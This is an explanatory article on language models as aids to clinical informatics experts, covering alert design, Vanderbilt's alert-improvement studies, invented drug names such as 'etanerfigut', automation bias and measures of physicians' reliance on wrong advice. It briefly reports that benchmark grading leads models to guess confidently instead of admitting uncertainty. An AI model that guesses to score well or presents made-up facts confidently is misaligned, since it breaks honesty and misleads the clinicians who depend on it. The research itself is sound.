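# Language models as support for expert judgement in clinical informatics, and how well experts verify their suggestions

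## What does it mean to use a language model to support an expert in clinical informatics?

Clinical informatics is the design, maintenance and study of the information systems used in patient care. Clinical informaticians combine medical knowledge with an understanding of software and of how hospitals run. *Core Content for the Subspecialty of Clinical Informatics* (Gardner, Overhage and colleagues, 2009) defined the field's scope when American medicine was considering making it a formal subspecialty. It includes building and refining decision support among an informatician's main tasks, along with finding out what information clinicians need and choosing, installing and evaluating the systems that supply it.

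Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, informaticians and clinicians have also been able to use language models, which are trained to predict text and can answer questions and write drafts. They have tried using them to propose changes to the rules behind a hospital's alerts, draft replies to patients' messages, turn recorded consultations into draft clinical notes (using tools called AI scribes), and advise on diagnosis and treatment. In each case the output is a suggestion, which a qualified person may accept, change or reject. Safety depends heavily on verification, which means checking the suggestion against the patient, the record or another source before acting on it, rather than just reading it and finding that it sounds sensible.

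### Alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals keep each patient's diagnoses, test results, medicines and notes in an electronic health record (EHR), software that clinicians also use to place orders. Clinical decision support (CDS) gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations during care. Its most familiar form is the alert, a message that appears when the record meets certain conditions. For example, one alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center warns a pharmacist verifying an order for the blood thinner warfarin if the patient has had no INR (a test of how quickly the blood clots) in the past seven days. The inclusion and exclusion rules that determine when an alert fires are called its alert logic.

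Alert logic can use only what is in the record, and it is easy to get wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant to help nurses arrange a consultation for suicidal inpatients. It fired on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, when it should have checked the reason for admission. A patient admitted for a broken hip could trigger it because of an old diagnosis of depression.

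*Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a study in which primary care clinicians in the Veterans Affairs system received more than 100 alerts a day. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians override or ignore about 90% of alerts, usually with good reason, because the alert is irrelevant, comes at the wrong moment or rests on an incomplete picture of the patient. But clinicians who dismiss alerts all day may stop telling the critical ones from the useless ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. PSNet describes the case of a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts.

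If nine alerts in ten are useless, a perfectly attentive doctor will override nine in ten, so the 90% figure does not by itself measure fatigue, though people often use it that way. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, which few hospitals could measure from their existing override counts.

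Much of the work of fixing alerts has to be done in their logic, so that they fire for fewer of the wrong patients, and this takes expert time. Liu and colleagues add that reviewers often practise in a single area and may miss improvements that matter to colleagues who work differently, and that each further fix takes more effort once the easy ones are done. According to PSNet, developers also hesitate to remove alerts for fear of liability if a patient is then harmed. A tool that could read hundreds of alerts and propose specific exclusions would be useful even if many of its proposals were poor, provided that somebody caught the poor ones.

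### Why a false statement can read as well as a true one

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. To write, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Liu and colleagues describe two further stages of training for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on example answers people had supplied, then had annotators rank its outputs and trained it again to produce the kind they ranked highly. Later models have had a good deal more training and can often consult outside sources, but they still generate text fragment by fragment.

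The prediction step does not separate true statements from false ones. A drug name with a plausible beginning and the right ending for its class is a likely string of letters whether or not the drug exists. A made-up statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In a brief on AI in healthcare, AHRQ calls hallucination a structural consequence of how these models work and warns that the confident tone makes the errors hard to detect without careful review.

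Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some false output follows as a matter of statistics where the training text offers no pattern for telling correct statements from incorrect ones. The errors persist because of how developers grade their models. Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks rescored so that they stop penalising uncertainty. Until then, a reviewer should not take a lack of hedging in a draft as a sign that its content is sound.

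### Better than what?

Charles Friedman's "fundamental theorem" of biomedical informatics, proposed in 2009, is the classic statement of what such tools are for: a person working with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. He wanted the field to help people think rather than replace them.

Friedman's theorem is not a theorem in the mathematical sense. Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that nobody can deduce it from anything, that it is too general to falsify, and that computers brought into badly organised workplaces can make the work worse. These objections are fair, and the statement is more useful as a test to apply to each tool than as a law, though it is quite easy to confuse with two other tests.

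Write P for the person's score alone, M for the model's score alone, and PM for the score of the person using the model. Friedman's test asks whether PM is greater than P. Someone deciding whether the human check adds accuracy needs to know whether PM is greater than M. And a headline announcing that a model matches doctors is about whether M is at least as high as P, which leaves open what happens when a doctor uses it. These can all come out differently:

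| Task | Person alone (P) | AI alone (M) | Person with AI (PM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Physicians diagnosing written cases, with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The first two rows are experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, reported in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On the bird task, people and the AI together did better than either alone. On the hotel reviews, the AI helped people a great deal but would have done better without them. The third row is a randomised trial reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The physicians' two-point gain was not statistically significant (P = .60), so the trial did not show even Friedman's modest improvement, although the model alone far outscored them. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the gap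 between what a tool can do and what its user gets out of it is still important.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments of this kind, using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The researchers think this is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), and somewhat better when producing open-ended content, though that effect was not distinguishable from zero (0.19). This may be mildly encouraging for drafting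 and less so for diagnostic advice.

These experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so none used a current language model. They may also understate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same papers and found that most lacked features that would let participants learn, such as feedback on outcomes. Studies with feedback showed better results, though this finding is tentative.

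In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) propose that a health system which keeps improving the way people and AI work together "will outperform humans or AI alone". This is more ambitious than Friedman's original comparison because the person and machine together must also outperform the machine alone (PM against M), which is harder. The article is a viewpoint with no data of its own, and the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments was the opposite.

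### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. It partly explains why a person with a good tool can do worse than the tool alone, or worse than they would have done without it. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because no advice came (an omission error).

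In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students who flew without one missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges in front of them were always right. They still scored higher overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. A hospital that looked only at average performance would have considered this aid a success and missed the new errors.

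The same pattern appears in prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous medicine. The students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios without CDS, in 8.3% when the CDS correctly flagged it, and in 77.8% when the CDS was running but failed to flag it. They also left out a safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios when an alert wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% without CDS. The instructions had told them to double-check alerts in a drug reference built into the system. These were students in a simulation, and practising doctors may do better, but the result for missed alerts matters because people can easily overlook that the absence of an alert also acts as advice. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating CDS, calls treating a missing alert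 as reassurance "AI Omission Trust".

Over-reliance (accepting wrong suggestions) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones) are broader terms that describe the outcome without assuming a cause. Dismissing an alert is under-reliance only if the alert was sound. It makes little sense to measure only one of the two, since a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would never over-rely but would get nothing from the model. Researchers can measure both by recording a person's answer before showing the suggestion, and the resulting rates are called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

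### One suggestion, from prompt to use

Another Vanderbilt alert is meant to stop clinicians from ordering live virus vaccines for patients with weakened immune systems. Liu and colleagues pasted a description of the alert and its current criteria into ChatGPT and asked what to add, then asked about further immunosuppressant drugs. If the prompt omits or misdescribes a rule, the model's suggestions will be based on an alert that differs from the one in use. Comparing the prompt with the alert's live logic reveals such errors.

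One answer recommended adding biologic agents, "such as adalimumab, etanerfigut, and golimumab". Adalimumab and golimumab are real drugs, but etanerfigut does not exist. The intended drug was presumably etanercept, a real drug of the same class.

Five experts then reviewed this suggestion, which contained an invented drug name. On average, they rated it 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and 2.2 for being acceptable without edits. The ratings don't show whether any of them noticed the invented name, because a suggestion about transplant patients that contained no invented drug also got 2.2 for acceptability. Looking up each name in a drug reference would have exposed the fake one.

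If the suggestion goes forward anyway, an informatician has to turn it into codes that the EHR can match. A search for "etanerfigut" would return nothing, so the informatician would probably catch that mistake. The search would not reveal that a real drug did not belong on the list. To find that error, someone with clinical knowledge has to question the drug, or the team has to run the new logic in a test environment and look at which patients it selects.

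An expert can catch an error without fully correcting it. If the informatician deletes the nonsense word without asking what should have been there, etanercept may stay off the list. The alert would then not appear for a patient taking etanercept, and a doctor who assumed that no alert meant the vaccine was safe could order it. The only remaining safeguards would be monitoring after launch or a doctor who checks the patient's medicines herself.

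A model's drafts and advice pass through fewer steps before use than alert logic does. A clinician checks a drafted message against the chart and sends it without trying it in a test environment. A draft note has to match what was said in the room, which the clinician must remember or play back, and any mistake the clinician misses stays in the record for later readers to rely on. With diagnostic advice, the main safeguard is the clinician's own assessment, which is most useful if she made it before seeing the model's. A fault in alert logic can affect every patient whose record fits the rule, while a fault in a draft usually starts with one patient. But the hospital can spend weeks checking alert logic before launch, and the person checking a draft may have only a minute.

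## Can a language model help experts improve a hospital's alerts?

Improving alerts is one of the safer jobs to try a language model on, because a hospital can test alert logic for weeks before anyone relies on it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) tried this soon after ChatGPT came out. It could compare the results with the changes its own staff had recently written down after reviewing 84 of its alerts by hand.

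### Clickbusters

VUMC named the manual review Clickbusters and ran it as a competition, with points for each alert improved, gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy. Before Clickbusters began, the hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5% of them, according to *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022). Over two rounds in 2020, 24 volunteers chose alerts and took them through a ten-step process.

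A volunteer first read the alert's logic, its firing and acceptance figures, and its history. To see the alert as its users did, the volunteer then sampled cases where it had fired and read the comments clinicians left when they overrode it. Next, the volunteer checked the clinical evidence, listed possible improvements (including switching the alert off) and discussed them with the people affected. The last steps were to make the change in a development copy of the software, test that the alert appeared when it should and only then, release the change, and monitor what happened.

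The volunteers turned off 10 alerts, modified 42 and left 32 alone, and weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%. A news article from VUMC (2022) describes all of these firings as interruptive, but the hospital had only 42,982 interruptive firings a week to begin with. More than half of the fall (40,813) came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care management. The volunteer responsible was a primary care physician with no certification in building alerts. Excluding that alert, the first round removed about 8,200 weekly firings and the second removed 22,201, so Clickbusters shows no clear sign of the diminishing returns that people often expect from manual review.

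Some volunteers spent two hours on the work and others spent 20 or more, after the organisers had spent about 120 hours preparing. McCoy and colleagues counted only how often alerts fired, and did not measure whether patients fared better or whether anyone missed a warning they needed.

### The ChatGPT study

Liu and colleagues picked seven of the Clickbusters alerts. Besides the live-vaccine and warfarin alerts, they chose alerts about nausea after surgery, unnecessary X-rays or albuterol for children with bronchiolitis, artificial tears ordered more than six times a day, allergy lists that nobody had reviewed, and anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy. In each prompt, they described the alert, stated the relevant guideline if there was one, listed the current inclusion and exclusion criteria, and asked, "Are there any additional exclusions that should be added?" For groups of drugs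 or diagnoses, they asked follow-up questions about what else belonged on the list.

ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, produced 36 suggestions. VUMC's staff had made 29 for the same alerts during Clickbusters. The researchers shuffled the two sets within each alert and reworded human suggestions that cited VUMC's internal record numbers, since these would have revealed their source. Four physicians and a pharmacist, all with informatics training and experience of improving decision support, rated their agreement with eight statements about each suggestion, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They knew that the list mixed human and ChatGPT suggestions but not which were which.

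| Statement about the suggestion | ChatGPT | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| I understand it | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| It includes relevant concepts | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| It contains concepts useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| I can accept it without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| It leads me to recommend a workflow change outside the alert | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| It is redundant with the existing logic | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| It is inverted (for example, an exclusion that should be an inclusion) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
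| It may contribute to bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The staff's suggestions scored statistically significantly higher than ChatGPT's for usefulness and acceptance (both P < .001), and no other differences were significant. Two of ChatGPT's 36 suggestions averaged 3 or more for acceptance without edits. One would stop the bronchiolitis alert from firing for children in palliative care, and the other would stop the warfarin alert when an INR test was already pending. The staff's suggestions averaged 2.8 for acceptance, below the midpoint of the scale, so experts evidently wanted to edit most suggestions, whether the staff or ChatGPT had written them.

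Nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT, which was the result that drew most attention. Those nine were a quarter of the model's suggestions, while 11 of the staff's 29 suggestions (38%) reached the top 20. Six of the nine concerned the live-vaccine alert, where the task was largely to list more drugs and conditions that weaken the immune system. None of the nine concerned warfarin, painkillers in pregnancy, eye drops or allergy lists. The model seems to have helped most where an alert needed broad medical recall.

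ChatGPT helped less where the answer depended on how VUMC kept its records. For the nausea alert, it suggested considering patients who had been sick after earlier operations. A staff member pointed out that the alert already checked the problem list for this history, and should also check the last anaesthetic assessment. The experts scored the staff member's suggestion 3.4 for acceptance and ChatGPT's 2.0. In a Vanderbilt Health article, Liu argues that the model's suggestions can go beyond a single specialty, whereas human reviewers may understand an alert only as it appears in their own work. That is plausible, and the live-vaccine suggestions fit it reasonably well.

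The paper also reports that 27 of the 36 model suggestions had an overall score of 3 or more, but this figure overstates their quality. The overall score averages all eight items after reversing the last three, so a suggestion gets high marks on those three just for not being redundant, inverted or biased. A suggestion with ChatGPT's average marks on those three needs to average only about 2.1 on the other five to reach 3.

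### Etanerfigut and other mistakes

The suggestion containing the invented drug etanerfigut scored 4.8 for relevance, 4.6 for understanding and 4.4 for usefulness, which put it well within the top 20. Its acceptance score of 2.2 was low but higher than the average for ChatGPT's suggestions.

The written comments show that at least one expert noticed the invented name, but the paper does not report how many of the five did. The questionnaire had no item for factual accuracy, so an expert who noticed the invented name could show it only by giving a lower acceptance score or writing a comment. A high usefulness score might have come from an expert who saw the error but still liked the idea of adding biologic drugs, or from one who missed it.

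Another of ChatGPT's suggestions for the same alert was "Exclude: Patient is currently receiving radiation or chemotherapy treatment." One expert commented that only chemotherapy belonged in the exclusion, and Liu and colleagues classed the suggestion as partially correct. The suggestion scored 4.5 for usefulness.

The suggestion to exclude chemotherapy patients may have a bigger problem, which the paper does not discuss. The alert exists to warn clinicians about patients with weakened immune systems, including those on chemotherapy. If an informatician took the suggestion literally, it would turn the warning off for people who need it. A staff suggestion correctly proposed including these patients ("Add an active chemotherapy criterion"). Two more of ChatGPT's top-20 suggestions had the same flaw, with one excluding recent transplant patients and the other excluding patients on immunosuppressive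 therapy. The prompt asked for exclusions, which probably led to the mistake.

The experts presumably took "exclude" to mean keeping these patients away from the vaccine, since they wrote in their comments that they liked the idea. But their ratings for understanding varied far more on these three suggestions (standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.7) than on the model's other top-20 suggestions for that alert (0.5 to 0.6), so at least one expert may have been confused. The questionnaire asked about inversion, but the published list of top suggestions omits those ratings. Running the new logic on a test patient receiving chemotherapy, as the ninth Clickbusters step requires, would expose the error at once.

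The experts also disagreed about medical facts. For the nausea alert, ChatGPT suggested including patients on drugs that might raise the risk, such as certain antidepressants. Two experts found this useful. A third objected that antidepressants are not usually associated with nausea after surgery and that some studies suggest they reduce it. Someone would have to look up the evidence to settle this, rather than count the experts' votes.

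### Rating a suggestion and building an alert

The study supports using a model as a source of ideas for experts to build on. Liu and colleagues claim little more than that in the paper, although Liu called ChatGPT "already highly useful" for this purpose in VUMC's *ChatGPT tested for clinical decision support* (2023). A reviewer who is stuck may well benefit from a list of 36 ideas, 15 of which scored at least 3 for usefulness, especially when the list takes minutes to produce.

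But the raters stopped at about the sixth of the ten Clickbusters steps. Nobody turned a suggestion into working logic, tested it or monitored its effect on patients. In their comments, raters often objected that the suggestions did not account for how an alert is put into practice.

The study also did not measure how well experts verify a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted no errors, so they could not calculate what share the experts caught. An experiment that planted errors and asked experts to build the resulting alerts would provide much better evidence.

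The blinding was also weaker than it looks. ChatGPT's suggestions averaged 134 characters and the staff's 58, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the length and tone could have revealed the source. All five raters were co-authors of the paper, and all had worked on Clickbusters, where the human suggestions came from, so they may have recognised some of them.

The average of the five raters' scores had good reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect consistency). A single rater's reliability would be about 0.55 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which matters because few hospitals will have five experts available to rate each suggestion.

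Although Liu and colleagues appeal to Friedman's theorem, they did not test it. They compared ChatGPT's suggestions with people's. To learn whether people do better with ChatGPT's help, they would have needed some experts to revise alerts with it and others without it.

### Newer models on neighbouring tasks

GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, and today's models should make fewer errors like etanerfigut, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the alert study with one of them. The same Vanderbilt group has tried later models on related jobs, starting with the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert. Clickbusters volunteers read these comments as part of the fourth step, but VUMC collects about 86,000 a year.

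*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians' and GPT-4's summaries of 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Two physicians each read all the comments and wrote a summary for each alert, and GPT-4 summarised the same comments. Five experts then rated the 16 human and 8 model summaries without knowing which were which. GPT-4's summaries scored higher than the physicians' for completeness (3.4 against 2.7) and the same for accuracy (4.5). The abstract also reports that GPT-4's summaries were significantly more useful, but they scored 4.0 against the physicians' 3.9, and the P value of .011 is above the paper's own threshold of .01.

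People make mistakes in summarizing clinicians' comments too. Clinicians responded to an alert about preventing blood clots with comments such as "patient is ambulatory", meaning the patient was walking and did not need treatment. GPT-4 grouped these comments correctly. One human summary omitted the point, and another used "ambulatory" in the sense of "outpatient", although the alert fired only for inpatients.

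The experts found no hallucinations in the summaries. To be confident of that, or to judge whether the summaries were complete, they would have had to read almost 500 comments for each alert, and the paper does not report any check that they read them. The prompt had asked GPT-4 to list three to five real comments under each reason, which would have made spot checks easy. The researchers deleted these examples so that the model's summaries would look like the human ones. This made the comparison fairer, but a hospital using such a tool should keep the examples, as one participant requested.

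In a follow-up, the group studied order sets, which are bundles of orders for a particular situation, such as care after a knee replacement. VUMC has 1,496 of them. In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o five roles, including criticising the order set, searching the medical literature and checking drugs against a database. While developing the system, they removed one correct drug from each of 45 order sets and added one that did not belong. The system identified 41 of the missing drugs and 38 of the added ones. The researchers did not plant errors in the system's suggestions to test the reviewers.

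Three physicians, again co-authors, then rated 96 suggestions for nine unaltered order sets. They rated 54% as highly accurate but only 19% as highly useful, and identified no hallucinations. One of the three reviewed 639 suggestions for another 62 order sets and also judged 19% useful. The researchers used these judgements to fit a filter that removed 29% of the suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones, but still only about one in four of the remaining suggestions was useful. Correct but pointless suggestions still take time to review, and a long run of them could cause the same fatigue as bad alerts.

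The physicians often disagreed. In 44 cases, one gave a score of 4 where another gave 2. The researchers therefore also compared the suggestions with a year of real orders and found that 46% matched what clinicians were doing. For example, the model suggested adding the blood thinner apixaban to an order set, and doctors using that set had often ordered apixaban separately. This check needs no expert opinion, but it can only confirm that a practice is common, and a common practice may still be wrong.

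VUMC's alert records can also yield suggestions without a language model. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) describes a system that learned from users' responses to alerts in 2019. The changes that experts validated could have eliminated 9.3% of firings. Manual reviewers had already arrived at some of the same changes independently.

In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's only input was a written description of each alert, without information about who received it or what they did next. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, as of January 2026, studies of language models for improving decision support had not used individual patients' data to decide which alerts to suppress. A project called Clickbusters.ai plans to combine some of this information. Its page, *Building the movement*,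 promises free tools that will analyse alert firing data, summarise override comments and recommend specific changes, each of which clinicians will review.

### Turning an idea into codes

The experts in the 2023 study liked the suggestion about immunosuppressive therapy, but said that someone would first have to find the right value sets. A value set is the list of codes that represents a clinical concept in the record, such as all the codes for immunosuppressant drugs. If a code is missing from the list, the alert will not recognise the patients whose records use it.

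GPT-4o did badly when asked to write such a list from memory. In *Retrieve, Then Classify*, Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 11,803 lists in the Value Set Authority Center (VSAC), a public American library. GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.105, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a list for including the right codes and leaving out the wrong ones. Of the codes it returned, 48.6% appeared nowhere in VSAC. Some of those may be real codes that no published list uses, but a reviewer would have to look up every one to find out.

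Mukherjee and colleagues instead found similar existing lists, pooled their codes and had a classifier judge each code in turn, which raised the score to 0.298. A follow-up, *RASC+* (2026), uses a language model to judge the codes. The model can only accept or reject codes in the pool, so it cannot invent codes, but it also cannot add any that the pool lacks. The reviewer therefore has fewer invented codes to catch and should worry more about missing ones, which are harder to notice because an incomplete list looks normal.

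*Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) applies a similar approach to primary care. A search engine found candidate codes for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, and 33 models chose among them. Twenty-eight of the models had an F1 above 0.8. Coding a short phrase is much easier than assembling a complete list, so these scores should not be compared with the 0.298. Both benchmarks also graded the output against existing human answers. A hospital writing a new list has no such answers, so its reviewers have to grade the output themselves.

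Codes then have to be combined into rules. Researchers select patients from health records with "phenotyping algorithms", which combine diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates much as alert logic does. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations into Executable EHR Phenotyping Algorithms*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turn written descriptions of five such algorithms into database queries. Each model had to check its own work twice, once after outlining the logic and again after writing the query. Two experts from the team then scored the 30 queries on seven dimensions and looked for errors line by line.

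All the queries ran after minor fixes, but the experts found logic errors that could change which patients the queries select. One of o3's queries accepted a single diagnosis or test result as proof of autoimmune disease, when the specification required repeated diagnoses over time. Claude Opus 4.1 added autoimmune conditions that did not exist and left out real ones. In a query for kidney injury, it wrote "at least 3 times" the baseline test value where the specification said "more than 3 times". A reviewer with good medical knowledge would have no reason to object to that last error without checking the specification. Newer models have since replaced both, but the checking method is still good because the reviewers had a written standard to compare each line with. The models did best when the description spelled out the logic step by step, so a hospital can prevent some errors by documenting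 its rules that way.

Running a model's rules on patient data can reveal differences from clinicians' rules that reading would miss. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write rules for triaging patients with COVID-19. They ran the rules on data from 109 patients whom a hospital system had already triaged using rules written by senior clinicians. When the prompt did not name the variables to use, the models wrote rules for deciding who might have COVID-19 instead of rules for triage. When it did, average agreement with the clinicians' rules ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Even the best result differed on roughly 600 of the 3,277 assessments. A clinician should look at those 600, and some of them might show that the original rules were at fault. Sivasothy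 and colleagues see the output as a first draft that could save clinicians some rounds of revision.

A 13-week randomised trial tested a language model's suggestions in conditions closer to ordinary work. Ten certified coders, the staff who assign diagnosis codes to patients' records for billing and statistics, worked with and without the model's help. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (2026) reports that the model significantly reduced coding time and that accuracy held steady. Unlike the 2023 alert study, this trial measured what people achieved with the tool. Steady average accuracy could still hide a trade like the one among Skitka's students, if the coders avoided some of their old mistakes but accepted some of the model's.

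## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from a language model?

An average like the coders' can hide mistakes that people adopt from the model. To detect these, a team led from Heidelberg recorded 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's advice in a 2026 study. Physicians who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice gave up their answer about a third of the time. Figures from other experiments range from almost zero to about 80%, partly because the experiments measure different things.

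### What the average hides

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called CORA in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses a language model to answer the question from what it finds, and displays the passages the answer cites. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can download and run on its own computers.

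Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and its citations, marked whether each citation supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

After seeing CORA's answers, the 46 physicians improved their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Accuracy rose for 37 of them and fell for one. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

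Whether 23 is a lot depends on how many chances the physicians had to be misled. A wrong suggestion can cost a right answer only if the physician had one to begin with, and a right suggestion can rescue only a physician who was wrong. Two fractions, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, count just those cases:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
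- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. In the dermatology study, RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171 cases), so the physicians under-relied on CORA in the other 61 cases (36%). RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48 cases), so they over-relied on it in the other 17 (35%).

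The published counts are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians followed or were thrown off by wrong advice in only 17 of the 23 lost answers. In the other six, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues do not discuss these six. They are about 1% of the 473 cases where both were right, so they may be slips, or the physicians may have found the citations weak and lost confidence in a sound answer. Counting all 23 as over-reliance overstates it by about a third.

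In the 44 cases in the bottom row, the physician and the model both began with a wrong answer, and no physician went on to reach the right one. RSR excludes these cases because the physicians had no right answer to lose. It therefore cannot detect the harm done when a model repeats a clinician's mistake and makes the clinician more confident in it.

The table also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how well physicians check advice. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. A physician who copied every answer without reading it would on average have scored five points higher than the real participants, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. A hospital that ranked its reviewers by accuracy alone would place her near the top, even though she had passed on every one of CORA's mistakes.

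Average accuracy also depends on how good the model is. CORA gave physicians 171 chances to correct a wrong answer and 48 chances to abandon a right one. If those numbers had been reversed and the physicians had changed their answers at the same rates, they would have corrected about 31 answers and lost about 61, so the tool would have lowered their accuracy. People might well become warier of a model that bad, but only if they noticed how bad it was.

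Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians were selective about which advice they accepted, because automation bias would have pushed RSR towards zero. But automation bias can occur without RSR falling that low. The behaviour of Skitka's students is a standard example of automation bias, and they also ignored about a third of the wrong instructions they received.

The 35% figure may not apply directly to a clinic. It comes from 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 49%. The researchers used exam questions with fixed options, and only those for which CORA's search had rated its evidence sufficient, which was fewer than half of the 4,855 they started with. They also told physicians not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources, so the physicians could check CORA's answer only against their own knowledge and the passages CORA had selected.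 A clinician with a drug reference and a few minutes could check it more thoroughly. Everyone also answered twice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that users can verify an answer. In this study the physicians' own ratings of the citations were closely tied to whether they changed their minds:

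| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. They almost always resisted wrong answers that had no such support. In total, they gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice.

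The physicians had good reason to trust CORA when a citation appeared to support its answer. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Among the cases in the table with apparent support, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so deferring was usually the better choice.

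CORA was also right in two-thirds of the cases without apparent support (50 right, 25 wrong), and the physicians took its advice in only 17 of those 50. Judged by the score alone, they were too sceptical. But most hospitals would ask doctors to see evidence for an answer before adopting it, and it is hard to want doctors to stop doing this.

Chanda and colleagues think the problem is passages that are on topic but don't settle the question. A passage may discuss the right disease and drug but lack the fact that decides between two treatments. The display highlighted relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources, so that physicians wouldn't trust a passage just because it came from a famous textbook. A physician who sees familiar, accurate text under a wrong answer may take it as proof that the answer is right. The researchers suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than none,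 because it makes the answer look verifiable.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited, because the two cells contain only 23 and 25 cases. A single changed decision would move either percentage by about four points. The confidence intervals (17% to 53%, and 79% to 100%) are wide, but they don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

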